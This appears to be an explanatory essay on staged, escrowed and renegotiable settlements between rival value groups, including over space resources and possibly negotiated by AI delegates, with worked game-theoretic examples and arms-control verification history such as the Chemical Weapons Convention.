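# Staged, escrowed and renegotiable commitments in high-stakes settlements between rival values

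## What are staged, escrowed and renegotiable settlements, and why would anyone need them?

A value settlement is an agreement between groups with different values about who controls which resources, or how they may use them. A staged settlement delivers the resources in portions over time. In an escrowed settlement, a third party holds some of the resources until the parties meet stated conditions. A renegotiable settlement has a set date on which it ends or the parties must review it. Merchants, lawyers and diplomats have long used all three, mostly to protect against partners who might not keep their word. It is much less clear whether they help a party when the other side keeps its word but the deal itself was bad.

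### Dividing what nobody owns yet

Groups that want different things have room to trade. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) describes two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that destroys most wild habitat. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so at even odds each can expect 50. If the welfarists instead removed only the animals the ecologists care least about, such as insects, and kept some of everything else, Tomasik guesses that each side might value the outcome at about 60. The surplus is what the parties gain together from a deal compared with having none, which here is 10 for each side.

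The same logic applies when the stakes are much larger. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a case where most people want a pleasant, recognisably human utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as the universe can hold. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets a future close to the best it could ask for. This is a possibility to prepare for rather than a forecast, since *Stratified Utopia*, a forum essay with a similar picture, gives it a likelihood of about 5%.

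In a more political version, from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise pull far enough ahead to take everything. Each prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble between everything and almost nothing, but they can strike this deal only while the outcome is uncertain. Forethought rates deals between major powers as the most promising it considers, but also the least tractable.

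Space matters here because nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Even within it, the Sun puts out about a billion times the energy that falls on the Earth, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out. Existing law settles little about who may claim these resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of celestial bodies, but under the US-led Artemis Accords, described in the Stimson Center's *The Multi-Aligned in Orbital Space*, extracting resources does not in itself count as appropriation. China has been signing up countries to a rival lunar programme since 2023. The US and China already compete over the Moon's south pole, where there is probably a good deal of water ice, according to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*.

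### Why an AI might do the bargaining

The group whose interests are at stake in a negotiation is the principal, and the person or AI system that bargains for it is the delegate. Ambassadors and lawyers are delegates. AI systems may take over much of this work because they reduce the money and effort that bargaining takes. Forethought expects vast numbers of superintelligent delegates (AIs far more capable than any person) with ample time to look for arrangements that leave everyone better off. Some economists call the smaller commercial version of this a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents make agreements so easy to reach that people strike many bespoke deals they would not have bothered with before.

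Easy bargaining is useful only if the delegate stays loyal to its principal. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of someone who lets an AI agent use their bank account. That person does not want the agent to donate the money to charity, however good the cause, or to accept a poor trade because the other party asked nicely. Delegates will also differ in skill, as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found when AI buyers and sellers haggled over consumer goods. And a principal may be unable to check the delegate's work. Forethought suggests that the leaders who sign a great-power deal may not fully understand or trust the AI advice behind it.

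### The devices

A *tranche* is one portion of a transfer that the parties have split into stages. Before the giver hands over each new tranche, someone checks whether a *milestone*, a condition the parties agreed on in advance, has been met. If the receiver cheats after three tranches out of ten, the giver still has the other seven.

*Escrow* places an asset with a third party, who releases it only on stated conditions. A house buyer can deposit the price this way before the seller hands over the deed, so neither has to go first.

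A *sunset clause* ends an agreement, or part of it, on a set date unless the parties renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. Forethought suggests that in a world where machines do most of the thinking, an agreement could expire after a set amount of computation has been done since signing, because far more might happen in a calendar year by then.

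A *review clause* requires or allows the parties to reconsider the agreement at a set time, without necessarily ending it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. Any such clause needs a *fallback rule* in case the parties meet and fail to agree, and this rule can matter more than the meeting. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) runs for a renewable 16-year term with periodic joint reviews. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend it. According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), the agreement stays fully in force, and the three governments now meet every year until they either extend it or let it expire in 2036. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* treats the threat of expiry mainly as an incentive to hold the reviews.

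*Graduated reciprocal concessions* can begin without a signed agreement. One side makes a small concession, then makes a larger one only if the rival matches it. Forethought imagines the United States pledging to limit how much new electricity generation it builds each year, to slow an explosive AI boom, and keeping that pledge. China, which may not want the boom either, could then do the same.

### Breach and bad terms

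A settlement can go wrong in two ways. A party can *breach* it by failing to do what it requires, or the settlement can contain *bad terms*, meaning terms that a principal would have refused if its delegate had made no mistake and nobody had manipulated it.

A deal can turn out badly even if it was sensible when it was made. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has, in hindsight, paid for nothing, but buying the insurance was still reasonable. Forethought makes this distinction when it discusses which early deals a later authority should be able to cancel. The candidates are deals that were misjudged given what was knowable at the time, though Forethought admits that it will be hard to tell these apart from deals that someone merely regrets.

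The closest parallel to this distinction in the classic literature is in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1998). Fearon argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states involves two problems in sequence. States must first bargain over which of many possible arms or trade treaties to adopt, and then they must enforce it. Scholars of international relations had tended to classify each problem between states as either one of agreeing on an arrangement or one of preventing cheating. Fearon modelled the enforcement phase as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if the other retaliates in later rounds.

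The two phases conflict when states care a lot about the future. Fear of retaliation then keeps them honest, which is the standard result, but they also have to live with the terms for longer. That gives them more reason to hold out for better terms, so agreement may come late or never. The states in Fearon's model bargain for themselves. If they instead bargained through a delegate that could misread its instructions or be tricked, the bargaining phase could end quickly and smoothly on terms the principal would never have accepted.

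Treaty law also separates the two dangers. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend it. Articles 48 to 50 deal with defects in the original consent: error, fraud by another negotiating state, and corruption of a state's representative by another negotiating state. Ending a treaty releases the parties from future performance, but they keep the rights they acquired by carrying it out. If the treaty is instead found invalid, each party may require the others to restore, "as far as possible", the position that would have existed without it.

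The grounds for invalidity are narrow. An error counts only if it concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that formed an essential basis of its consent, and only if the state did not contribute to the error by its own conduct. If a delegate had every fact right but settled for too little, its principal cannot invalidate the settlement. Under Article 47, a principal can invoke the fact that its delegate exceeded instructions only if it told the other negotiating states about the limit before the delegate consented.

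This distinction divides the devices into two groups. Tranches, escrow and reciprocal concessions protect against breach. Wyse and colleagues illustrate the standard reason for wanting them with a customer who pays a builder for a house that will not be ready for over a year. The customer is exposed to *hold-up*, a demand for better terms once the money has gone and cannot be recovered. Each of these devices makes one side's next step depend on the other side's conduct. If the other side does everything it agreed to, the inspector passes the milestone, the escrow agent releases the asset, and the next concession follows on schedule, even if the terms are bad. Automatic enforcement makes it more certain that bad terms will be carried out. In one of the contracts that Wyse and colleagues designed for AI players of a board game, the software moves a promised chip at the agreed moment, however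 lopsided the bargain, and a player who cannot supply the chip drops to a score of zero.

Sunset and review clauses seem better suited to dealing with bad terms. The Antarctic signatories wanted a review partly because they did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove, and making Intelsat's first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought likewise recommends explicitly temporary commitments where people do not yet have the wisdom to know the right decision, such as on the use of space resources. But these clauses were meant to address ignorance that all the parties shared and could admit to each other. A principal whose delegate has been outwitted may not know that there is anything to review, and the party that outwitted the delegate has a strong incentive to keep the terms as they are.

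### Four ways a transfer becomes final

Bad terms are a serious problem when they lead to an *irreversible transfer*, one that no later decision, court or payment can undo in kind. If every transfer could be undone, bad terms would be little more than a nuisance. A transfer can be irreversible in at least four ways, which call for different precautions.

The receiver may consume the resource. For example, a receiver that has spent a star's energy output on computation can't give that energy back. It might compensate the giver with something else, but only if it has something else left.

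The resource may be physically out of reach. Tomasik imagined a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He calculated that delegates sent from its edge as radio signals would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take another 55 million to travel back. Even if the congress ordered a distant galaxy to give something back, nobody could easily check whether it had complied or stop it from destroying the inspectors. Tomasik concluded that the easiest time to divide the cosmos is before the first probes leave. Launching them could be quick. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. These craft might build radio telescopes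 on arrival and listen for further instructions, so they could conceivably be recalled, but only by someone they obey.

Beings with claims of their own may occupy the resource. Suppose the receiver has settled a star system with people, or with digital minds that have moral standing. The receiver could still physically return the system, but doing so would mean evicting the inhabitants, or putting them under a government whose values they do not share, to correct a mistake they had no part in. Waiting for them to die out would not solve the problem either, since digital minds might last for millions of years.

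Finally, the receiver may use the resource to gain power over the giver. Forethought warns that a country which seized unclaimed resources in the solar system could convert a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by outgrowing its rivals, without attacking them. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty, a process Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". In a milder form, the receiver dominates nobody but keeps what it holds. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds one can refuse to give it up. In both cases, the giver loses the resource and the means to insist on compensation.

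### A and B divide 100 units

Suppose communities A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide, such as a hundred star systems that both regard as equally good. B would have agreed to an even split, but A's delegate accepts 30 units. The delegate may have overestimated B's readiness to walk away, or B's delegate may have found an argument that works on AI systems like it.

A therefore stands to lose 20 of the 50 units it could have had. Getting 30 may still be better than having no deal, so the agreement may not look like a mistake to anyone in A who reads it. B has not breached the agreement and does not intend to. It will respect A's claim to the 30, pass every inspection and take the agreed 70. If B receives all 70 on the first day and immediately burns them, sends them beyond recall, settles them or uses them to arm itself, A cannot recover its 20 units, whatever it learns the next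 day.

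## How does dividing a deal into stages keep the parties honest?

Staging protects against a partner who, unlike B in that example, might not keep its word. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He described two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does the same. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and because both can see this, neither wants to pay first. If they split the donations into many small ones, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one small payment at a time.

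Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because the parties expect to make further agreements, which are worth more to them than anything they could gain by cheating now. Dividing a deal into stages creates a similar incentive for parties who will never deal with each other again, because someone who skips the third payment loses the other side's fourth, fifth and sixth.

Schelling also advised negotiators facing a major issue to settle minor ones first, as practice. A record of successful small bargains also lets either side propose the next one without looking desperate. He worried that if East and West settled all their small disputes and had only the "ultimate issue" left, a permanent settlement of territory and armaments, they might find it hard even to open talks.

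### The last tranche

Suppose A and B each hold 100 units of a different resource and agree to swap them, but no court can enforce the deal. Each values a unit it receives at 1.5 and a unit it gives up at 1, so in the full swap each side gives up 100 in value and receives 150, a gain of 50.

If A hands over all its units at once, B can take them and keep its own 100. A would be foolish to go first unless B would lose at least 100 by cheating. B could arrange that by posting a bond of 100 with someone both sides trust, but that would tie up as much value as B owes under the whole deal.

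Now suppose A and B swap in ten rounds, with A delivering 10 units in each round before B delivers 10 in return. After A's first delivery, B could save 10 by sending nothing back, but it would lose the nine remaining rounds, each worth 5 to it. The table shows how B's position changes over the swap.

| A's tranche that B has just received | B's further gain if both sides finish | B's further gain if it stops, with no bond | B's further gain if it stops, with a bond of 10 |
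|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | +35 | 0 | −10 |
| 5th | +15 | 0 | −10 |
| 8th | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 9th | −5 | 0 | −10 |
| 10th | −10 | 0 | −10 |

After A's tenth tranche, B has received everything it will get, and it saves 10 by sending nothing. A can foresee this, so it won't send the tenth tranche. The ninth round then becomes the last, and A won't send that tranche for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the swap never starts. Splitting the deal into a thousand tranches would not help, because one of them would still be the last. An AI delegate might reason this far back even if people don't.

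A bond of 10 solves the problem, because B then loses as much by withholding its last tranche as it saves. A slightly larger bond makes sending it strictly better for B. A can therefore send its tenth tranche and expect to gain 5 on the round, and both parties cooperate in the earlier rounds too. A needs no bond, because it never owes B anything at the end of a round. With equal tranches, the bond has to cover one tranche rather than the whole deal.

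The tranches do not have to be equal. B will keep going as long as the tranche it owes is no larger than its bond plus its gain from the remaining rounds. At these values, that gain is half of what A still has to send, so the early tranches can be large but the last ones must be small. If each tranche is two-thirds the size of the one before, starting at about 34 units and ending below 1, a ten-round deal needs a bond of less than 1 unit.

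This allows a very small bond, but A has to risk 34 units on its first move with a partner it has never tested. The schedule also depends on A being right about B's values. If B actually values a received unit at 1.2, the remaining rounds are worth only about 13 to it, and it will keep the first 34 and quit. Equal tranches with a bond of 10 are more robust because they work for any B that gains even a little from each round.

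### Exchange between software agents

Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1990s, when they began to design programs that would buy and sell on their own. Such a program can cheat and disappear more easily than a shopkeeper, because it only has to shut itself down and the victim may never find out whose it was. Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, worked out when two such agents could trade without legal enforcement. In their method, the goods and the payment are split into chunks, and the agents take turns delivering them. A sequence of chunks is safe if, at every step, each agent expects more from the rest of the exchange than from vanishing with what it already has.

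*eMediator* (Sandholm, 1999) describes a planner that looks for such sequences. The user enters the buyer's valuation and the seller's cost at each stage of delivery, and how much gain each side would give up to protect its reputation. This concern for reputation serves the same purpose as the bond in the swap between A and B, because without it the final delivery would be unsafe. The planner then looks for the safe plan with the fewest chunks and warns the user if no safe plan exists.

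The main attraction of dividing a deal into chunks was avoiding a middleman, since escrow companies at the time charged about 5% of the contract price. Dividing a deal also has costs, and Sandholm thought the method best suited to goods that are cheap to divide, such as information and computing services. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, a 2002 paper by Sandholm and Wang, put this method into one framework with reputation and with third parties who step in only if an exchange fails. Which exchanges are possible depends on the costs of transferring the goods, the penalties for cheating and the escrow fees. By this standard, a hundred similar star systems would be easy to trade in lots of ten, but a single ecosystem would be hard to trade in parts.

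### Giving more and more without a final step

The last-stage problem also disappears if nobody knows which round will be the last. In the swap, if each round has at least a two-thirds chance of being followed by another, B can expect to gain at least 10 from later rounds, which covers the tranche it owes. But A and B have only 100 units each and will eventually run out.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, analysed a game in which the players can avoid a last step even though the total is finite. The game has infinitely many periods. In each one, two players simultaneously choose a level of cooperation, such as the total number of units each has handed over so far, and neither can ever lower its level. A player's payoff in each period falls with its own level and rises with the other's. Players discount the future by a factor δ, so if δ is 0.9, a payoff next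 period is worth 90% of the same payoff now.

In most theories of repeated cooperation, players punish a cheat by going back to not cooperating. When players can't take back what they have given, they can punish a cheat only by giving no more. So they can't move to full cooperation in one step, because each would then have nothing left to withhold. They can't take a last step later either, because a player who knew that the other would give nothing further would rather skip its own final contribution. If there is any cooperation at all, its level must keep rising forever and approach a limit that it never reaches.

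A player's reward for its step today is the other player's next step, one period later. On the best path that treats both players alike, this reward, discounted by δ, exactly offsets the loss from today's step, which determines how large each step can be. Suppose, as in the swap, that a player loses 1 per period for each unit it gives and gains 1.5 for each unit it receives. Each step must then be 1/(1.5 × δ) times the size of the one before. With a δ of 0.9, this ratio is about 0.74, so each player hands over roughly 26 units in the first period, 19 in the second and 14 in the third. After ten periods, each has given 95 of its 100 units without needing a bond.

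Because of the delay, the players lose about 22% of the surplus they would have had from swapping everything on the first day if δ is 0.9, and about 2% if δ is 0.99. If δ is two-thirds or less, no cooperation is possible, because the steps would never get smaller and their total would exceed 100.

In this example payoffs rise in a straight line until the players reach the efficient level of cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas got a different result for smooth payoffs, where each further unit of cooperation reduces the giver's payoff by a little more than the last. In their example, a player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The efficient level is 1, but the players never reach it. With a δ of 0.8, they start at 0.4 and rise gradually towards 0.8.

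Close to the efficient level, another exchange of steps gains each player almost nothing, while a player who skips their own step still avoids nearly the full loss from taking it. At a level of 0.9, a player loses 0.9 per unit by taking a small extra step and gains 1 from the other's matching step, a net gain of only 0.1. Whenever the ratio of loss to benefit per unit exceeds the discount factor δ, each step has to be larger than the last. Steps that keep growing would carry the players past the efficient level, which no equilibrium allows, so the path has to flatten out where that ratio equals δ.

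Players who discount the future at all never reach full cooperation, however patient they are, though the shortfall shrinks as they become more patient. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, their level of cooperation approaches 0.99, where 1 is full cooperation. Even with a δ of 0.8, their payoff eventually gets close to 0.48 per period, compared with 0.50 under full cooperation. The slow climb to that level reduces their payoff more, bringing the discounted average down to 0.40.

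Staging works much less well when payoffs jump suddenly. In another of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, each player benefits steadily as the other's level rises, and gets a large bonus when it reaches 1. However patient the players are, neither ever takes the step that would give the other the bonus. Very patient players average about 0.5 each, compared with the 1.5 each would get from completing the deal. This is a reason not to rely on staging alone for anything that is worth much more whole than nearly whole. For example, a group that wants to keep a habitat intact may get little from owning nine-tenths of it.

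In an earlier version of the paper, Lockwood and Thomas let players take back a percentage of what they had given. This makes cheating more tempting, since a cheat can withdraw past contributions as well as withhold new ones, but it also makes punishment harsher. When the percentage was small, the harsher punishment outweighed the temptation, and players could cooperate more than when they could take nothing back. In the linear case, this held for any degree of reversibility. An irreversible transfer is therefore a problem for the giver even on good terms, because the giver loses a way to make the other side perform.

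### Starting small with a stranger

So far, A has known that B is selfish and calculates its own interest correctly, and A can plan around that. Often, though, A won't know whether B intends to honour the deal at all. The economist Joel Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a long-term partnership in which neither side knows the other's intentions. The partners set the stakes together, and each then decides on its own whether to cooperate or betray. They start small and raise the stakes over time. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson showed that good partners can always establish cooperation this way, however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

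In the swap, staging can make the deal worthwhile for A even if A thinks B is probably dishonest. Suppose A puts the chance that B is honest at only 5%. Sending 100 units at once would be a bad bet, with a 5% chance of gaining 50 and a 95% chance of losing 100. But if A sends one unit first and continues only if B reciprocates, it risks 1 unit for the same 5% chance at nearly the whole gain of 50. On average, A comes out ahead by about 1.5.

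This calculation assumes that a dishonest B would grab the first unit. But a patient cheat would return the first few units and wait for a tranche worth stealing. The stakes therefore have to rise slowly enough that a cheat would rather take something small now than wait. In Watson's paper on commitment, the arrangements that are best for the partners expose cheats quickly. Exposing them takes longer if the partners keep renegotiating the plan.

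Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested starting small on 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. In each round, a sender chose to place no, low, medium or high trust in a receiver, who then returned or betrayed it. In the baseline version, the sender got 24 points and the receiver 15 if there was no trust. High trust gave them 56 and 42 if the receiver returned it, but 0 and 80 if the receiver betrayed it. Low trust was safer but less rewarding, giving them 32 and 22 if returned and 20 and 42 if betrayed.

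After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust, and the senders knew this. Other students played the same game without the two middle options, so a sender had to choose between high trust and none. This let Kartal and colleagues compare gradual trust with all-or-nothing trust.

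The experiment had four versions, which differed in how risky all-or-nothing trust was. In the baseline, a sender who never trusted could expect 96 points over a match. A sender who trusted fully until the first betrayal could expect 224 from an honest receiver and 72 from a dishonest one, so trusting was worthwhile if the chance of honesty was above about 16%. The computer alone accounted for 12.5%, so only a few honest humans were needed to reach the threshold. The table gives each version's threshold and the joint efficiency the students achieved, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation throughout).

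| Version | Share of human receivers who must be honest for all-or-nothing trust to pay | Joint efficiency, gradual | Joint efficiency, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 15.0% | 0.266 | 0.314 |
| Trust gains the sender less | 23.8% | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| Trust gains the sender less, and three receivers in eight are computers that always betray | 41.7% | 0.130 | 0.012 |

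Starting small clearly helped in the riskiest version, where most senders given an all-or-nothing choice never trusted anyone. It did harm in the baseline, because senders used up rounds on cautious tests when trusting fully from the start would have worked better. The differences in the two middle versions were not statistically significant.

But joint efficiency is a questionable measure for a party that is afraid of being cheated. In the baseline, the pair earns 80 points in the first round when the sender shows high trust and the receiver betrays it, compared with 54 when the sender shows low trust and the receiver honors it. Gradualism looks better when judged by the senders' own results. They did significantly better with it in the riskiest version, and the difference was not significant in the other three. In the baseline, the receivers lost out because of the senders' caution.

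Receivers' behavior at low stakes was also weak evidence of how they would behave at high stakes. When senders in the baseline opened with low trust, 59% of the human receivers returned it, but only 24% did when senders opened with high trust. Many receivers said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had imitated the honest computer at low stakes in the hope of getting more later.

Receivers also tended to be more honest when the sender could not test them. One explanation from Kartal and colleagues is that when people are tested frequently, they infer that nobody expects them to be honest, and some then stop trying.

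The random ending matters for these results. Kartal and colleagues contrast them with a 2004 experiment by Brown and others, in which employers and workers dealt with each other for a limited number of periods. Successful pairs in that experiment had high wages and high effort from the start, rather than building up gradually. When the parties know when their dealings will end, they have less future business to protect after each period, and so less reason to stay honest as the stakes rise.

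When a settlement transfers a fixed stock to an unfamiliar partner, the first tranches should be small because A knows little about B, and the last should be small because B has little left to lose. In the swap between A and B, ten rounds of 2, 8, 31, 21, 14, 9, 6, 4, 3 and 2 units would meet both requirements with a bond of only 2. But A would have 31 units at risk in the third round, whereas equal tranches would never expose more than 10. If A has misjudged B, it would have been better off with equal tranches and a larger bond.

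### When a party misjudges what the deal is worth

In all of this work, the parties know what the terms are worth to them. Lockwood and Thomas's players know exactly what they lose and gain from each step, and the students knew the payoffs in points. Sandholm's planner is only as good as the valuations the user enters.

Suppose instead that B's delegate has misjudged A's resource, and that a unit of it is worth 0.8 to B rather than 1.5. B then loses 2 in every round and 20 over the whole swap. A delivers each tranche on time, so nothing in the schedule stops the swap. If B's principal discovers the mistake after three rounds, it can walk away and forfeit its bond of 10, which is better than losing another 14. If it discovers the mistake after six rounds, finishing loses it only another 8, so B does better to complete the swap.

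## Who decides that a stage is complete, and what if they are wrong?

In the swap between A and B, each side could count the units as they arrived. Most milestones take more judgement. If B has promised to scrap missile launchers or to leave a habitat alone, A needs someone to go and look, and a rule for what happens if the two sides disagree about what that person saw.

Suppose A will release its fourth tranche once B has scrapped 100 launchers. The terms must specify whether inspectors count the launchers B scraps or the launchers it still has, because B could scrap 100, build 100 replacements and have as many as before.

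The terms also have to say who inspects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance under their two-party nuclear treaties. Agreements among many countries rely on a third party, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors also worked in Iran. No inspector is certain, so the terms need a standard of proof. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of what might be enough. If B turns the inspectors away, A will want to presume a breach, as nuclear inspectors can.

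If a stage is complete only when A and B both say so, A can withhold its agreement to demand better terms, which is hold-up. If a stage is complete unless both object, B can pass its own stage by not objecting. A third party avoids both problems, but governments rarely give one the whole decision. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and states decide what to do about them. This is slow, but unlike software that pays out as soon as a milestone passes, it leaves time to contest a wrong finding.

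### The rule of 1961

In 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in writing on how the stages of disarmament should follow one another. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin negotiated through the summer. That September, Zorin and Stevenson (1961), the two countries' ambassadors to the UN, submitted the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*. Its goal was to abolish nearly all national armed forces in a fixed sequence of stages with time limits.

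Under the fourth principle, states would move to the next stage only after a review of the last one and "upon a decision that all such measures have been implemented and verified". The statement does not specify who would make that decision. Any new inspection arrangements required for the next stage also had to be ready, so a government could keep every promise and still have to wait. The sixth principle gave inspectors access "without veto" to every place they needed to see.

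The fifth principle required balance, so that no state gained a military advantage at any stage. Balance also limits the damage if the inspectors are wrong, because a mistaken finding that halts the programme halfway leaves neither side exposed, and they can argue about it in relative safety.

Zorin accepted all but one sentence of the American draft, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*. That sentence would have had inspectors verify the forces each side kept as well as the forces it gave up. The Americans saw little use in watching the Soviets destroy 100 missiles without knowing how many were left, but the Soviets considered it espionage for foreigners to count the missiles they were still entitled to. McCloy took the sentence out of the joint text and restated the American position in a separate letter.

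### Sohn's zones

To get around this problem, Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, suggested disarming by territory instead of by type of weapon. In The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, he describes the Soviet position as inspection in proportion to disarmament, so that a 10% cut in arms would bring a 10% increase in inspection.

Each country would divide its territory into zones, say ten, and distribute its arms so that the zones had about the same military importance. The other side, or a lottery, would then pick one zone. Inspectors would search all of that zone and see its arms destroyed, while the other nine stayed closed. The opened zone would remain open, and the process would repeat until the whole country was disarmed and open to inspection. This would give the Soviets inspection in proportion to disarmament, since a country that had disarmed a tenth of its territory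 would have opened a tenth. Within that tenth, the Americans could inspect everything.

The United States' 1962 draft disarmament treaty included a version of this. Each country would declare how many weapons it had in every zone, but reveal their exact locations only in a zone the others picked. Inspectors could then compare the declaration with what they found.

The method works like letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. A country that doesn't know which zone will be opened first takes a risk by hiding weapons in any of them. If it has hidden weapons in three of its ten zones, there is a 30% chance that the first zone opened contains some, a 53% chance that at least one of the first two does, and a 71% chance that at least one of the first three does. If it has put them all in one zone, there is only a 30% chance that the first three zones opened include that one, though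 opening all ten is certain to include it.

These figures assume that inspectors find whatever is in an open zone and that nobody moves the weapons first. American officials who studied the idea found that catching weapons moved between zones would require most of the inspectors to watch transport. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* also advised against any agreement that restricted inspectors to critical components, because a country could always find a technical way around it.

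### Sixteen years late

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force on 29 April 1997, set staged deadlines. Countries had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. The treaty's annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, requires each country to declare beforehand the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every storage site, a map of the bunkers and a detailed inventory.

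Russia took until 2003 to destroy the first 1% of its stock, which was due in 2000. In December 2006, five of the six countries with declared stocks obtained extensions of the final deadline, according to *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006), published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. South Korea got until 2008, India until 2009 and Libya until 2010, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Only Albania, which had a small stock of mustard agent, looked likely to finish on time. The United States and Russia got until April 2012, and in return the other members added an inspection requirement, according to the trade publication Inside Defense.

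The treaty allowed no extension beyond 2012, but the United States, Russia and Libya missed that date too. In remarks quoted by the Arms Control Association, the head of the OPCW had asked members to view the coming failure "dispassionately and objectively". In their decision of December 2011, the members noted the three countries' "unequivocal commitment" to the treaty and, according to the Arms Control Association, avoided treating the delay as bad faith. Russia finished in 2017. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline and 11 years after the final one.

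This patience was probably wise. The countries were destroying their weapons under inspection, and a formal finding of breach would not have sped up construction of the destruction plants. But the other members also had little choice, because they had no next tranche to withhold. India finished destroying its own weapons in 2009, and its doing so did not depend on American progress. In the swap between A and B, by contrast, a late delivery from B stops A's next one.

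Inspectors could also confirm the destruction only of what countries had declared. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new government reported chemical weapons that he had concealed. The treaty does let any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. However, no member has ever used this power (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

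### What an alarm is worth

Inspectors can miss a breach or report one that never happened. Suppose an inspector catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5% of the stages in which B complies, and B commits a breach in one stage out of ten. In 1,000 stages there will be 100 breaches, of which the inspector catches 90. The inspector will also raise false alarms in 45 of the 900 compliant stages, so 90 of the 135 alarms, or two in three, will be correct.

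If B is honest in all ten stages, the inspector has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing it at each stage and a 40% chance of wrongly accusing it at least once.

The inspector can trade one kind of error for the other by requiring more or less evidence before raising an alarm. The rates for the lenient and strict inspectors below are illustrative, and B again breaches in 10% of stages.

| Inspector | Breaches caught | False alarms in compliant stages | Alarms that are right | Chance of a false alarm over ten compliant stages |
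|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 1% | 87% | 10% |
| Middling | 90% | 5% | 67% | 40% |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 35% | 89% |

The strict inspector hardly ever misses a breach but will almost certainly interrupt an honest ten-stage deal. The lenient one rarely interrupts an honest deal but misses four breaches in ten. An alarm is also less likely to be correct when the partner is more trustworthy. If B breaches in only 1% of stages, about 15% of the middling inspector's alarms are correct.

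How much A should worry about each error depends on how many rounds are left. In the ten-round swap, A gains 5 from each honest round and loses the 10 it hands over if B cheats. Suppose A can't tell by itself whether B's units are genuine, and learns the truth one round after the inspector reports. If the middling inspector raises an alarm after the first round and A stops for good, A gives up 45 if B was honest. If A continues, it loses another 10 if B was cheating. If there is a one-in-three chance that B is honest, the expected gain from continuing is 15 and the expected loss is about 7, so A should continue. With only two rounds left, the expected gain falls to about 3 while the expected loss is still about 7, so A should stop. The expected gain and loss are equal when four rounds are left.

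A can't announce this policy, though, because B would have little to fear from cheating early. It would do better to pause and send a second inspector. If the second is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, and A stops only when both raise an alarm, A will still catch 81% of breaches. About 97% of its stops will be justified, and the chance of wrongly stopping an honest ten-stage deal falls from 40% to 2.5%. But the second visit adds nothing if both inspectors rely on the same forged records, because they will make the same mistake.

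### What inspectors could check in an agreement about AI

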